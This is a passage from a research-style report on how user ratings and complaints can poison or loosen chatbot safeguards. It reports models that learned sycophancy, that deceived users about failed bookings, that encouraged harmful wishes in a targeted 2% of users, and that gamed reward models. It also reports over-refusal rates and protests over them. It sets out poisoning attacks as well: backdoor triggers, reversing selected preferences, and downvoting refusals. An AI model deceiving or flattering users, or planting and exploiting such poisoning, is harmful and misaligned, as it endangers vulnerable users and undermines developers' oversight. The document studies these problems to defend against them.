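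The chatbot itself was harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 comparisons, before the backdoor survived both stages of RLHF. In the second stage, the chatbot writes new responses and the reward model scores them, so the attacker controls neither the responses nor the scores. A backdoor limited to one harmful topic needed only 3%. Rando and Tramèr thought poisoning 5% was probably impractical for an attacker, but warned that data would be harder to keep clean if developers automatically used feedback from millions of untrusted chat users.

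An attacker can also have more effect by choosing carefully which labels to falsify. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a chatbot write longer answers, which cost more to produce, by reversing 5% of the preferences in its training data. They took the comparisons in which people had preferred the shorter response, discarded those where a reversal would have greatly affected safety, and reversed the ones with the largest difference in length.

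The resulting chatbot gave a longer answer than an unpoisoned one to 73.10% of prompts, compared with 57.09% when Wang and colleagues instead reversed randomly chosen comparisons in which people had preferred the shorter response. The careful attack also did less visible damage. An automatic checker rated 9.90% of the chatbot's answers as harmful, compared with 13.65% after the random reversals and 7.41% with no poisoning. But the attacker needed to see the whole dataset and reverse other people's preferences, while a chatbot user can choose only among their own conversations.

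### Whether the number or the share matters

Some of the results above give poisoning as a number of examples, and others as a share of the data. The difference matters a lot for a popular chatbot. If the harm depends on the share, millions of honest ratings will outweigh those from a small group of attackers. If it depends on the number, 200 poisoned ratings could do as much harm among ten million as among 2,000.

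Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, present the best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and hid documents in the training data to teach the models to write gibberish after a secret phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

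Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned chatbots to comply with harmful requests that contained a secret phrase. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. These attackers had more power than a user who can only rate answers, because they wrote the harmful answers.

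Theoretical work seems to suggest the opposite. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculated how many poisoned comparisons an attacker would have to add to existing data to teach a simplified model a chosen behaviour. In their formulas, this number grows with the amount of existing data, and for DPO it also grows as the chosen behaviour moves further from the reference model's. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, interpret this to mean that the attacker's task grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

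That reading is too strong, because most of the formulas Nika and colleagues derive are upper bounds. They give a number of comparisons that is sure to be enough, but a smaller number might also work. The paper does prove a minimum for DPO, but that minimum falls as the existing dataset grows, so it cannot show that larger datasets are safer.

Yang and colleagues derive a different minimum, for an attacker who reverses existing preferences in a simplified version of DPO. When the model behaves as the attacker wants, the honest data pulls it back with a total force *G*. Each reversed preference cancels a fixed amount of that force, at most 2*β*, so the attacker must reverse at least *G*/(2*β*) preferences. Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no attack with a given number of reversals can succeed. In their experiments, they built a successful attack into the data, such as 7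 reversals among 50 comparisons, and checked whether their methods could find it, so the results give little indication of how many reversals a real attack would need.

If ratings act as a pull on the model, honest ratings of the behaviour under attack should counter the attacker's pull, while honest ratings of unrelated responses should add little or nothing. This fits the experiments in which the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their proportion. When Souly and colleagues enlarged their fine-tuning data, they added ordinary harmless requests and kept the number of correct refusals equal to the number of poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues diluted false financial news with general feedback, and they suspect that this feedback failed to cancel the attack because it was about other things.

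Rando and Tramèr argued that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. When they poisoned 3% of the data and ran the second stage of RLHF twice, the chatbot trained on more poisoned prompts than in a single run at 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker. But the reward model in the 3% experiment had also learned the secret word less well, which could explain the result. In their other tests, the size of the dataset stayed the same, so the number and the share rose together, and the 5% threshold could equally be a threshold of about 2,100 comparisons.

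### Downvotes aimed at refusals

An adversarial user who wants a chatbot to refuse less often can ask for something forbidden and press thumbs-down when it refuses, with no trick needed to elicit the refusal. None of these experiments trained a model on such ratings, so their effect has to be inferred.

Under the KTO formula, a downvote on a refusal appears to make that refusal less likely without specifying what should replace it. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the probability removed from disapproved responses to spread across other responses, at least if the model has already trained on good ones. Some of that probability could go to a harmful answer and some to a refusal in different words.

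Downvotes should also have little effect on firm refusals. In the model with two possible responses, the push from a thumbs-down is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is now the probability of refusing. At the start of training, a downvote on a request that the chatbot refuses 99% of the time would push only a fiftieth as hard as a downvote on one that it refuses half the time. The ratings would then mostly affect responses to borderline requests. Many wrongful refusals probably occur on such requests, so some of the change could be an improvement.

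Praise for a harmful answer is more precise, because it specifies what the model should do instead. Liu and colleagues found such praise in chatbot logs, often during jailbreaks. The attacker must first get a harmful answer to praise, which is difficult if the chatbot rarely gives one. But a chatbot that can follow harmless instructions already has many of the skills it would need to follow harmful ones. In that respect, the attack is more like the one on computer code, which worked, than the one about the invented animal.

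Refusals also differ from invented animals because other training data covers them. A developer's own examples of correct refusals would counteract the attack, so attackers might need to supply a substantial share of the relevant feedback instead of a few hundred ratings. Feedback from aggrieved users would counteract the developer's examples. If the 1,560 complaints in the first row of the complaint table were all downvotes, each one, justified or not, would push the chatbot towards ending fewer conversations.

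Ethayarajh and colleagues show that when people disagree about which of two responses is better, KTO moves the model towards the majority's choice, provided that good and bad ratings carry equal weight. That is reassuring when many kinds of people ask the same question. But when the request is for help with a weapon, most of the people who can see and rate the refusal wanted the weapon, so an honest majority may never form.

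It is unclear how far these findings apply to deployed chatbots. Hillel and colleagues used small open models and did not test commercial systems, whose developers may filter ratings before training, combine them with other data, or use them only for monitoring. Later training could also undo the damage. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls an attack's ability to survive such changes its *persistence*. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors, but did not test whether any would survive the full safety training that a chatbot normally receives.

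A direct test would start with a chatbot that refuses harmful requests reliably and feedback that includes honest ratings of its refusals. Researchers would add downvotes on correct refusals, varying both their number and their share of the feedback, and retrain the chatbot each time. They would then need to measure how often it answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, since a chatbot that refuses less often may have become less safe, more accurate or both.

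## What sincere approval and one-sided complaints do to a safeguard

Ratings can weaken a safeguard even if nobody intends them to. Users may sincerely like a response that is bad for them, and training on their approval will produce more such responses. Sincere complaints can also lead the people who monitor a safeguard to loosen it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of honesty. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the problem, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

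OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which score a response for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, alongside changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

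Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose an honest response scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering response scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a share *v* of the total weight, the honest response scores 0.8 − 0.3*v* and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3*v*. The honest response scores higher as long as *v* is below one third. Two changes that each moved a fifth of the total weight to approval would pass if tested separately, but together they would raise *v* from 0 to 0.4, and training would favour flattery.

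OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, which gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so OpenAI was partly checking the model with the same kind of data it had used for training. A model that had learned to win approval would tend to pass such a test whether or not its answers had improved.

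Afterwards, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy, and let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned an opt-in early testing phase, though the volunteers may differ from other users in the same way reviewers differ from other customers.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had changed several things at once and did not report a test that removed only the ratings, so we cannot tell from this episode how much of the sycophancy they caused.

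### Simulated users who reward harm

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model learns mainly from user approval. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its responses. The researchers trained the model with KTO on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

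They built four settings in which a harmful response could earn a better rating than a good one.

| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
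| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In the therapy setting, the original model would have discouraged the user, so the training had undone a safety behaviour.

Not everyone who talks to a chatbot about drug use wants encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, only some of whom rewarded harmful support. Those users' background information suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result resembles the backdoors that attackers plant with poisoned data, but it arose without an attacker. A developer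 who read a random sample of these conversations would find almost nothing wrong.

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the damage. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data helped little, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the chatbot switched from lying about successful bookings to a form of deception that is harder to detect, nudging users away from booking at all. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter recognised most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained.

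Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after the training. When only 2% of users rewarded harm, the trained model no longer differed from the original. Adding the safety examples improved some test scores without making the therapy chatbot much safer, so a developer could have concluded the problem was solved.

The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated and designed to reward harm, so it does not measure how many real people rate responses this way. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough, and Liu and colleagues' finding that some users praise a model for not refusing suggests that such a minority exists. The experiments also gave approval far more influence than it would have if a developer combined ratings with other rewards, as OpenAI does.

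### Why Meta limited its use of thumbs

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is Meta's detailed account of working with such ratings in a product. It describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted people to chat more. It trained separate models to predict how users would react to a response, including whether they would give it a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

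In a small study, both predictions largely agreed with Meta's preference model, which had learned from the choices of trained annotators. The team nevertheless found them unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, because the chatbot could exploit four biases:

- *Delayed feedback.* Users often skipped rating an early clarifying question and rated the final answer instead, so the thumbs model favoured long answers over questions.
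- *Ending bias.* Users tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the thumbs model rewarded flattery.
- *Uneven ratios.* The balance of positive and negative ratings varied between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model could predict ratings by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the response.
- *Confounding context.* The models relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest response.

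At least two of these biases could also affect safeguards. A chatbot that is unsure about a request can ask what the user intends instead of refusing, but the first bias would discourage such questions. The fourth bias could make a good response look bad because it followed a refusal that annoyed the user.

The twelfth version, V12, gave the team another reason for caution. Before each release, the team measured how often its reward models preferred the new version's responses to the old one's. V12 won 70.7% of these comparisons on conversations from real users, where a typical successful version won 50% to 65%, but only 43.7% on internal test conversations. In a seven-day A/B test, V12 then raised *engagement breadth*, a measure of how regularly people used the chatbot, by only 0.05%. It lowered *engagement depth*, a measure of how much active users used it, by 2.9%. The previous version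 had raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%.

Nie and colleagues concluded that V12 had learned to raise its reward model scores in ways that did not please people. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and consider 60% ideal. However, the reward models that V12 exploited were trained on annotators' preferences, so its failure is weak evidence about thumbs in particular. It suggests that even a more carefully collected signal becomes unreliable when a model is optimized too strongly for it.

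Meta still used some user signals. Its system generates several candidate responses to a prompt, ranks them partly by predicted thumbs-ups and continuations, and keeps good ones as training examples. For wrongful refusals, the team relied on annotators, who marked whether each response had refused a normal request. By the last version, the rate of such refusals on user traffic had fallen from over 20% to under 5%, according to an automated judge. None of the twelve measures that Nie and colleagues chart across versions counts misses, although each version also had to pass a separate safety review.

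### How justified complaints loosen a threshold

Complaints can weaken a safeguard even if no model is trained on them. Many safeguards give each conversation a risk score and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces wrongful blocks but increases misses, the harmful conversations that get through. If people complain about wrongful blocks but not about misses, a developer who adjusts the threshold in response to complaints will only raise it.

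Suppose the chatbot in the invented example works this way and handles the same mix of conversations every month. As in the last row of the complaint table, 40% of wrongly blocked users complain. Reviewers identify every justified complaint and discard the rest. If more than 15 justified complaints arrive in a month, the managers raise the threshold by one step. Each step halves wrongful blocks but also lets through a tenth of the abusive conversations that the chatbot would otherwise have ended.

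| Steps taken | Wrongful blocks | Justified complaints | Rightful blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 160 | 7,600 | 2,400 |
| 1 | 200 | 80 | 6,840 | 3,160 |
| 2 | 100 | 40 | 6,156 | 3,844 |
| 3 | 50 | 20 | 5,540 | 4,460 |
| 4 | 25 | 10 | 4,986 | 5,014 |

After four steps, the chatbot misses half of all abusive conversations instead of a quarter. Nobody lied and the reviewers made no mistakes.

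The drift stops when *a1* times the number of wrongful blocks no longer exceeds the managers' limit. The number of misses doesn't affect where it stops, so the safeguard could settle at the same threshold whether the missed conversations were mildly rude or dangerous. With a limit of zero, the managers would continue until wrongful blocks had almost disappeared. If they counted every complaint, including those from the 2% of rightly blocked users who object, they would need 22 steps to get down to 15 complaints. By then the chatbot would end only about 750 of the 10,000 abusive conversations.

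Some of this loosening may be worthwhile. The first step prevents 200 wrongful blocks and adds 760 misses, or 3.8 misses for each wrongful block prevented. The second step adds 6.8 misses for each one, and the fourth adds 22. If the managers consider a wrongful block five times as bad as a miss, they should stop after the first step. If they consider it thirty times as bad, all four steps are justified. To decide how many steps to take, they need an estimate of the misses, which they cannot get from complaints.

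The model assumes that misses produce no complaints, which is too simple for the most serious harms. Relatives, journalists or courts may learn that a chatbot encouraged someone to hurt themselves, and the developer then faces pressure to tighten the safeguard. A developer who responded only to such cases would drift toward making it too strict, because reports of harm do not show how many harmless conversations a stricter threshold would block. In practice, the threshold may swing between too lenient and too strict.

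### Protests over ChatGPT's safety router

OpenAI faced both kinds of pressure over GPT-4o. The Decoder mentions reports that the model may have assisted suicides. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a *safety router*, which could pass a message on a sensitive or emotional topic to GPT-5 or a reasoning model even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that each switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). Paying customers objected strongly. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, they could not turn the router off, and it was not very clear when the router had acted.

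OpenAI later invited questions on Reddit about a new model, GPT-5.1, and received more than 1,200 comments, most of them complaints about other matters. Users wrote that the router had reacted to venting about work, harmless romantic language and fictional violence in games of Dungeons & Dragons. Some neurodivergent users said that blocked content and overly cautious responses had made it harder to use ChatGPT to organise their thoughts. The Decoder points out that the forum attracts unusually engaged users, while OpenAI designed the router for a much broader audience, most of whom never choose a model.

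These complaints overlapped with a campaign on X to save GPT-4o, under the hashtag #keep4o. It began in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. OpenAI brought the old model back within days, but the campaign continued. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Users made specific demands in 27,560 of them. They wanted OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions in 46% of these posts, wanted continued access to GPT-4o in 42%, and opposed changes to the model's behaviour, such as routing and safety restrictions, in 21%. A language model sorted the posts. Wu has so far published only preliminary checks of how reliably it identified users' reasons, and no checks of how reliably it identified their demands.

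In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the first days of the campaign. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o, often as a companion, and 13% described relying on it, for example in creative work. The sample came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate in public. Neither study tried to identify dishonest posters. Still, most of the reasons found in both studies are those of aggrieved users. People who wanted to keep a companion or a working method were not asking for anything OpenAI's policy forbade.

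A sincere protest can still be a poor guide to safety. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can influence them to oppose its removal, which would make their attachment a safety concern in itself. The paper interprets #keep4o as grief rather than a rational assessment of what users had lost. This seems too sweeping, since in 28% of the posts where Wu found a stated reason, users complained that no other model was an adequate replacement. A user who is too attached to GPT-4o can also be right that a fictional sword fight needed no intervention.

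OpenAI has since conceded part of the users' case. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reports that in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that restrictions introduced for mental health reasons had made ChatGPT less useful to many people without mental health problems. He said OpenAI could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases because it had new tools and had mitigated the serious issues. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) promised to address unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses. These statements support the protesters' claim that wrongful blocks were a problem, but they contain no estimate of how many there were.

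OpenAI said that feedback from its loudest users had shaped its newer models, but it still retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. The company also measures how well its models respond in conversations about psychosis, self-harm or emotional dependence, both before and after deployment. Such measurements can reveal failures that no user reports, so a company needs them if it wants to relax a safeguard without drifting.

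### What users notice and model judges miss

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give a reason not to replace user feedback with another AI model's judgments, even if ratings reward flattery and users don't complain about misses. They asked two models to revise flawed answers in 1,000 examples from real conversations, with and without a user's comment on what was wrong. The larger model resolved the problem in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it. The smaller model resolved it in 53% and 26%, respectively.

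A stronger model then compared the two revisions of each answer. When only the revision based on feedback had resolved the problem, this judge preferred it just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The judge could also declare a tie, so 34% is not necessarily worse than guessing, but it often failed to recognise a real correction. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, which seemed to influence the judge's choice.

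They also suspected that a model judging answers overlooks the same problems it cannot fix when writing them. To test this, they planted errors in good answers so that they knew which revisions were correct. The larger model chose the correct revision 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix by itself, but 72.2% of the time for errors it could fix only with feedback.

The results for real conversations are less certain. There, an automated judge decided whether a revision had addressed the user's comment, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with human annotators' (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The judge could also count a revision as a success if it gave an adversarial user a forbidden answer. To exclude purely personal wishes, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model discard comments that should not apply to everyone asking the same question, which removed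 about half of them. They tested only revisions of single answers and did not train a model on the feedback.

None of the planted errors was a wrongful refusal, but the same weakness could affect the review of refusals. If a model refuses a harmless request because it misunderstands the subject, a similar model may approve the refusal for the same reason, and the user's complaint may be the only sign of the mistake. The experiment also suggests how much the detail in a written complaint helps. The larger model corrected 86.3% of the planted errors with no feedback, 89.7% in a smaller test where it was told only that something was wrong, and 95.6% when the feedback explained how to fix the error.

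## Filtering and weighting users by trust

A developer that wants to learn only from honest users can try to work out which users to trust. Researchers at Meta faced this problem in 2022, when the company put an experimental chatbot online and began collecting ratings from the public. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) divides users into *helpers*, who give honest feedback, and *trolls*, whose feedback is careless or malicious, and compares several ways of removing the trolls' feedback before training. In its task, which is simpler than rating a chatbot, each user submits short messages labelled safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns from the labels to tell the two apart.

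### Filters that compare users with a model

The simplest filter removes individual examples whose labels disagree with a model's predictions. The developer gets these predictions through *cross-validation*, which means splitting the data into several parts and predicting each part's labels with a model trained on the others. The developer then trains the final classifier on the remaining examples. A variant keeps the disputed examples but reverses their labels.

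A second filter counts how often each user's labels differ from the model's and discards everything from users who exceed a limit. One odd label may be a slip, but someone whose labels are wrong eight times out of ten is probably a troll. The developer can also combine the two filters by first discarding the worst users, then removing the disputed examples from everyone else.

Ju and colleagues also tried a softer version, which gives each example a score:

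score = α · f + (1 − α) · g

Here *f* is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, *g* is the average of *f* over the same user's other examples, and *α* sets the balance between them. Suppose *α* is 0.5 and the model assigns a label a probability of 40%. If the user's other labels average 90%, the score is 0.65, and if they average 20%, it is 0.30. With a cut-off of 0.5, the developer would keep the label in the first case and remove it in the second.

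### Seven kinds of simulated user

Ju and colleagues built a benchmark called SafetyMix to compare the filters. They took real messages with known correct labels, assigned about ten to each simulated user, and changed the labels to imitate six kinds of troll. One test had only helpers. In each of the others, half the users were helpers and half were trolls of one kind. The table gives the average of the final classifier's error rates on safe and unsafe messages, so a classifier that labeled everything safe would score 50%.

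| Users mixed with helpers | No filter | Remove examples | Remove users | Remove both | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpers only) | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Ordinary trolls: reverse 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Master trolls: the same, with messages that are hard to classify | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls: label 80% at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
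| Safe trolls: mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe trolls: mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight trolls: submit only hard unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, the combined filter cut the classifier's error from 31% to 12%, not far from the 8% it reached when the researchers removed every troll example by hand. Only removing users worked less well, partly because it also discarded the fifth of their messages that these trolls label correctly.

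Gaslight trolls are the closest match to someone who praises a chatbot's harmful answers, and none of the filters helped against them. Removing users raised the error from 21% to 38%. Ju and colleagues suspect that the model had no correctly labelled messages of this kind to counter the trolls' labels. That does not fully explain the result, because the user filter removed 63% of the trolls' examples and nothing else, which should have reduced the error. Each run used only 200 training messages, so the exact figure of 38% may be partly due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain why every filter failed.

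The filters also removed a lot of honest feedback. With ordinary trolls, 46% of the examples the combined filter discarded had correct labels. Filtering was still worthwhile because half the users were trolls. When all users were helpers, removing some of them raised the error from 4% to 6%.

The simulated trolls did not try to evade the filters. A real adversarial user could label most messages honestly, stay below the limit, and lie only about the one topic they cared about.

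### Ratings from a public chatbot

Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website, where adults in the United States could press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on any message and give a reason for disliking it. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *BlenderBot 3* that users rated about 7% of its messages. Paid crowdworkers who judged the same messages agreed with 79% of the dislikes and 70% of the likes. The researchers counted a message as disliked if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it, which made agreement with likes harder to reach, so these figures don't show that 30% of the likes were dishonest.

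Ju and colleagues tested their filters on 527 messages that people had typed to BlenderBot 3. The soft filter, which also uses a user's other messages, identified bad messages more accurately than a filter based on each message alone. However, the test covered only rude or nonsensical messages, not dishonest ratings.

In a better test a year later, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, trained models to predict whether people would consider a response good, using either 94,428 ratings from BlenderBot 3's users or 22,928 labels from crowdworkers. They also tested how well each model distinguished safe messages from unsafe ones.

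| Training data | Accuracy on good and bad responses | Accuracy on safe and unsafe messages |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| User ratings after removing users with high disagreement | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Crowdworker labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworker labels and filtered user ratings | 89.2% | 87.6% |

The filter helped a little, but replacing the users' ratings with a quarter as many independent labels from crowdworkers helped much more. The comparison favours the crowdworkers, because other crowdworkers decided which responses counted as good. The last row is the most important for safeguards. Adding filtered ratings to the crowdworkers' labels made the model slightly better at judging responses in general but worse at recognising unsafe messages, so a developer who checked only the first column would have kept the ratings.

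Xu and colleagues also found that people who behave badly can give honest ratings. They called a conversation adversarial if a classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. In these conversations, crowdworkers approved of 81% of the responses that users had liked and 77% of those that users had not rated, so a thumbs-up was still somewhat informative. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 92% and 85%. When users in adversarial conversations complained that a response was off topic, crowdworkers agreed about as often as they did with other users. A filter that excluded people because of what they typed would discard these ratings, along with most feedback about blocks, since blocked users are those whose messages a safeguard has flagged.

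### Estimating how each person errs

A developer can also keep everyone's labels but weight them differently. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to do this for medical records, where several observers may record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the true one.

The method begins with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority's choice for each question. It uses this guess to estimate how often each person makes each kind of mistake, then uses those error rates to improve the guess. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing, giving more weight to people who often agree with the emerging consensus and less to people whose answers bear no relation to it.

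The method can get as much information from a consistent liar as from a careful reviewer. In the invented example, the odds that a block is wrongful are 1 to 19. A careful reviewer calls 95% of wrongful blocks wrongful, but also 5% of rightful ones. If this reviewer calls a block wrongful, the odds rise by a factor of 95 ÷ 5 = 19, to even. If a troll gives the opposite of the right answer 95% of the time, the odds rise by the same factor when the troll calls a block *rightful*. A person who answers at random does not change the odds, and neither does someone who calls every block wrongful, because they would say the same whether or not it was.

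*Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) tested a closely related method on simulated users. Each of 200 messages received labels from five of the 50 users, and helpful users made mistakes 5% of the time. In the most extreme case, 90% of the users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels. The method still recovered the correct labels with high accuracy, whereas a majority vote would usually pick the wrong one. When the trolls chose labels at random instead, the method was very inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote.

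The calculation can sort messages into two groups, but it doesn't show which group is safe, because honest users and consistent liars produce the same pattern of agreement. Ilagan assumed that the larger group was safe, which is reasonable for the messages of a decent chatbot. The equivalent assumption for blocks is that most are rightful. That is true in the invented example, but a developer who assumed it would be assuming part of what it wanted to find out.

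These methods are also hard to apply in practice because they need several people to judge the same case, and usually only one user sees a blocked conversation. To get more judgments, the developer would have to show private chats to strangers, a concern that Ilagan raises. Ilagan's method also needs each person to have used both labels, so it could not estimate the reliability of a user who had complained once and never rated anything else. The standard model assumes that people make mistakes independently, so if five reviewers share the same misunderstanding of biology, it treats their agreement as five separate pieces of evidence.

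### Honest users whom the classifier misjudges

If a developer measures users' trustworthiness by how often their feedback agrees with a safeguard's decisions, the users who are wrongly blocked most often will look the least trustworthy, because every complaint about a wrongful block counts as a disagreement.

Suppose 1,000 users each label 20 of their own requests as permitted or forbidden, and the developer compares these labels with its current classifier's output. Fifty of the users are biologists, each of whom has asked eight harmless questions about pathogens that the classifier wrongly flags as attempts to build a weapon. Another 50 users are adversarial, and each has labelled eight forbidden requests as permitted. The remaining 900 users each disagree with the classifier about one request.

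| Group | Users | Disputed labels per user | Disputed labels in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 900 | 1 of 20 (5%) | 900 |
| Biologists | 50 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 400 |
| Adversarial users | 50 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 400 |

A filter that removes anyone with more than 30% disagreement discards both the biologists and the adversarial users. No other limit can separate them, because their scores are identical. The filter also removes the 400 labels that could have corrected the classifier's mistake about pathogens.

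Afterwards, the classifier looks better because the share of labels that dispute its decisions falls from 8.5% (1,700 of 20,000) to 5% (900 of 18,000), but it still blocks the same biologists. If the developer then removes the remaining disputed examples, the share falls to zero. The same could happen to people who write in a dialect that the classifier tends to mistake for abuse.

Cross-validation gives some protection, because its model learns from the users' labels instead of copying the current safeguard. If half the users were biologists, the model would probably learn that questions about pathogens are usually harmless, and its predictions would no longer conflict with their labels. A group of 50 may be too small for this, especially if its members ask about many different organisms. Adversarial users get the same protection if there are enough of them. When Ju and colleagues tested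 their filters on BlenderBot 3's messages, they used an existing safety classifier as the judge, so a group that this classifier misjudged would have had no protection.

It is unknown how much these filters harm honest minorities in practice. The helpers in SafetyMix were all alike and labelled ordinary messages, so there were no honest users whom the model consistently misjudged. Its results show how well the filters remove trolls when the honest users are all alike, and probably understate the harm to honest minorities.

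### Trust from a track record

Instead of asking whether someone agrees with a classifier, a developer can ask whether their past judgments turned out to be right. Community Notes, a system on the social network X, does something like this. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, each rater receives a trust score:

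trust = (s − 10h) / t

Here *t* is the number of the rater's ratings that count towards the score, *s* is the number that matched the note's final status, and *h* is the number of notes they called helpful that other raters strongly considered abusive. The system uses a rater's judgments in its second round of scoring only if their score is at least 0.66. Someone who matched the outcome 15 times out of 20 has a score of 0.75 and passes, but if they also called one abusive note helpful, their score drops to 0.25. Ratings count only if they were made before the outcome was known, so nobody can build up trust by rating notes that others have already settled.

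A filter that trusts raters who agree with the consensus can be manipulated, because the raters also determine the consensus. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the system's published algorithm on simulated ratings and added raters who marked every helpful note as unhelpful. The trust filter removed most of these raters when there were few of them. Once they made up about 12% of all raters, they shifted the consensus so far that they appeared to agree with it, so the filter stopped removing them and the algorithm published no helpful notes.

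A developer can avoid this circularity by having independent reviewers check some of each user's past reports and giving more weight to users whose reports were right. This assumes that past honesty predicts future honesty, which an adversarial user can exploit by making accurate reports for a while or buying an established account. Estimating one user's accuracy also takes many reports. If reviewers uphold eight of a user's ten reports, the 95% confidence interval for that user's long-run accuracy runs from about 44% to 97%. Most people a chatbot wrongly blocks will have no record, because it has never blocked them before.

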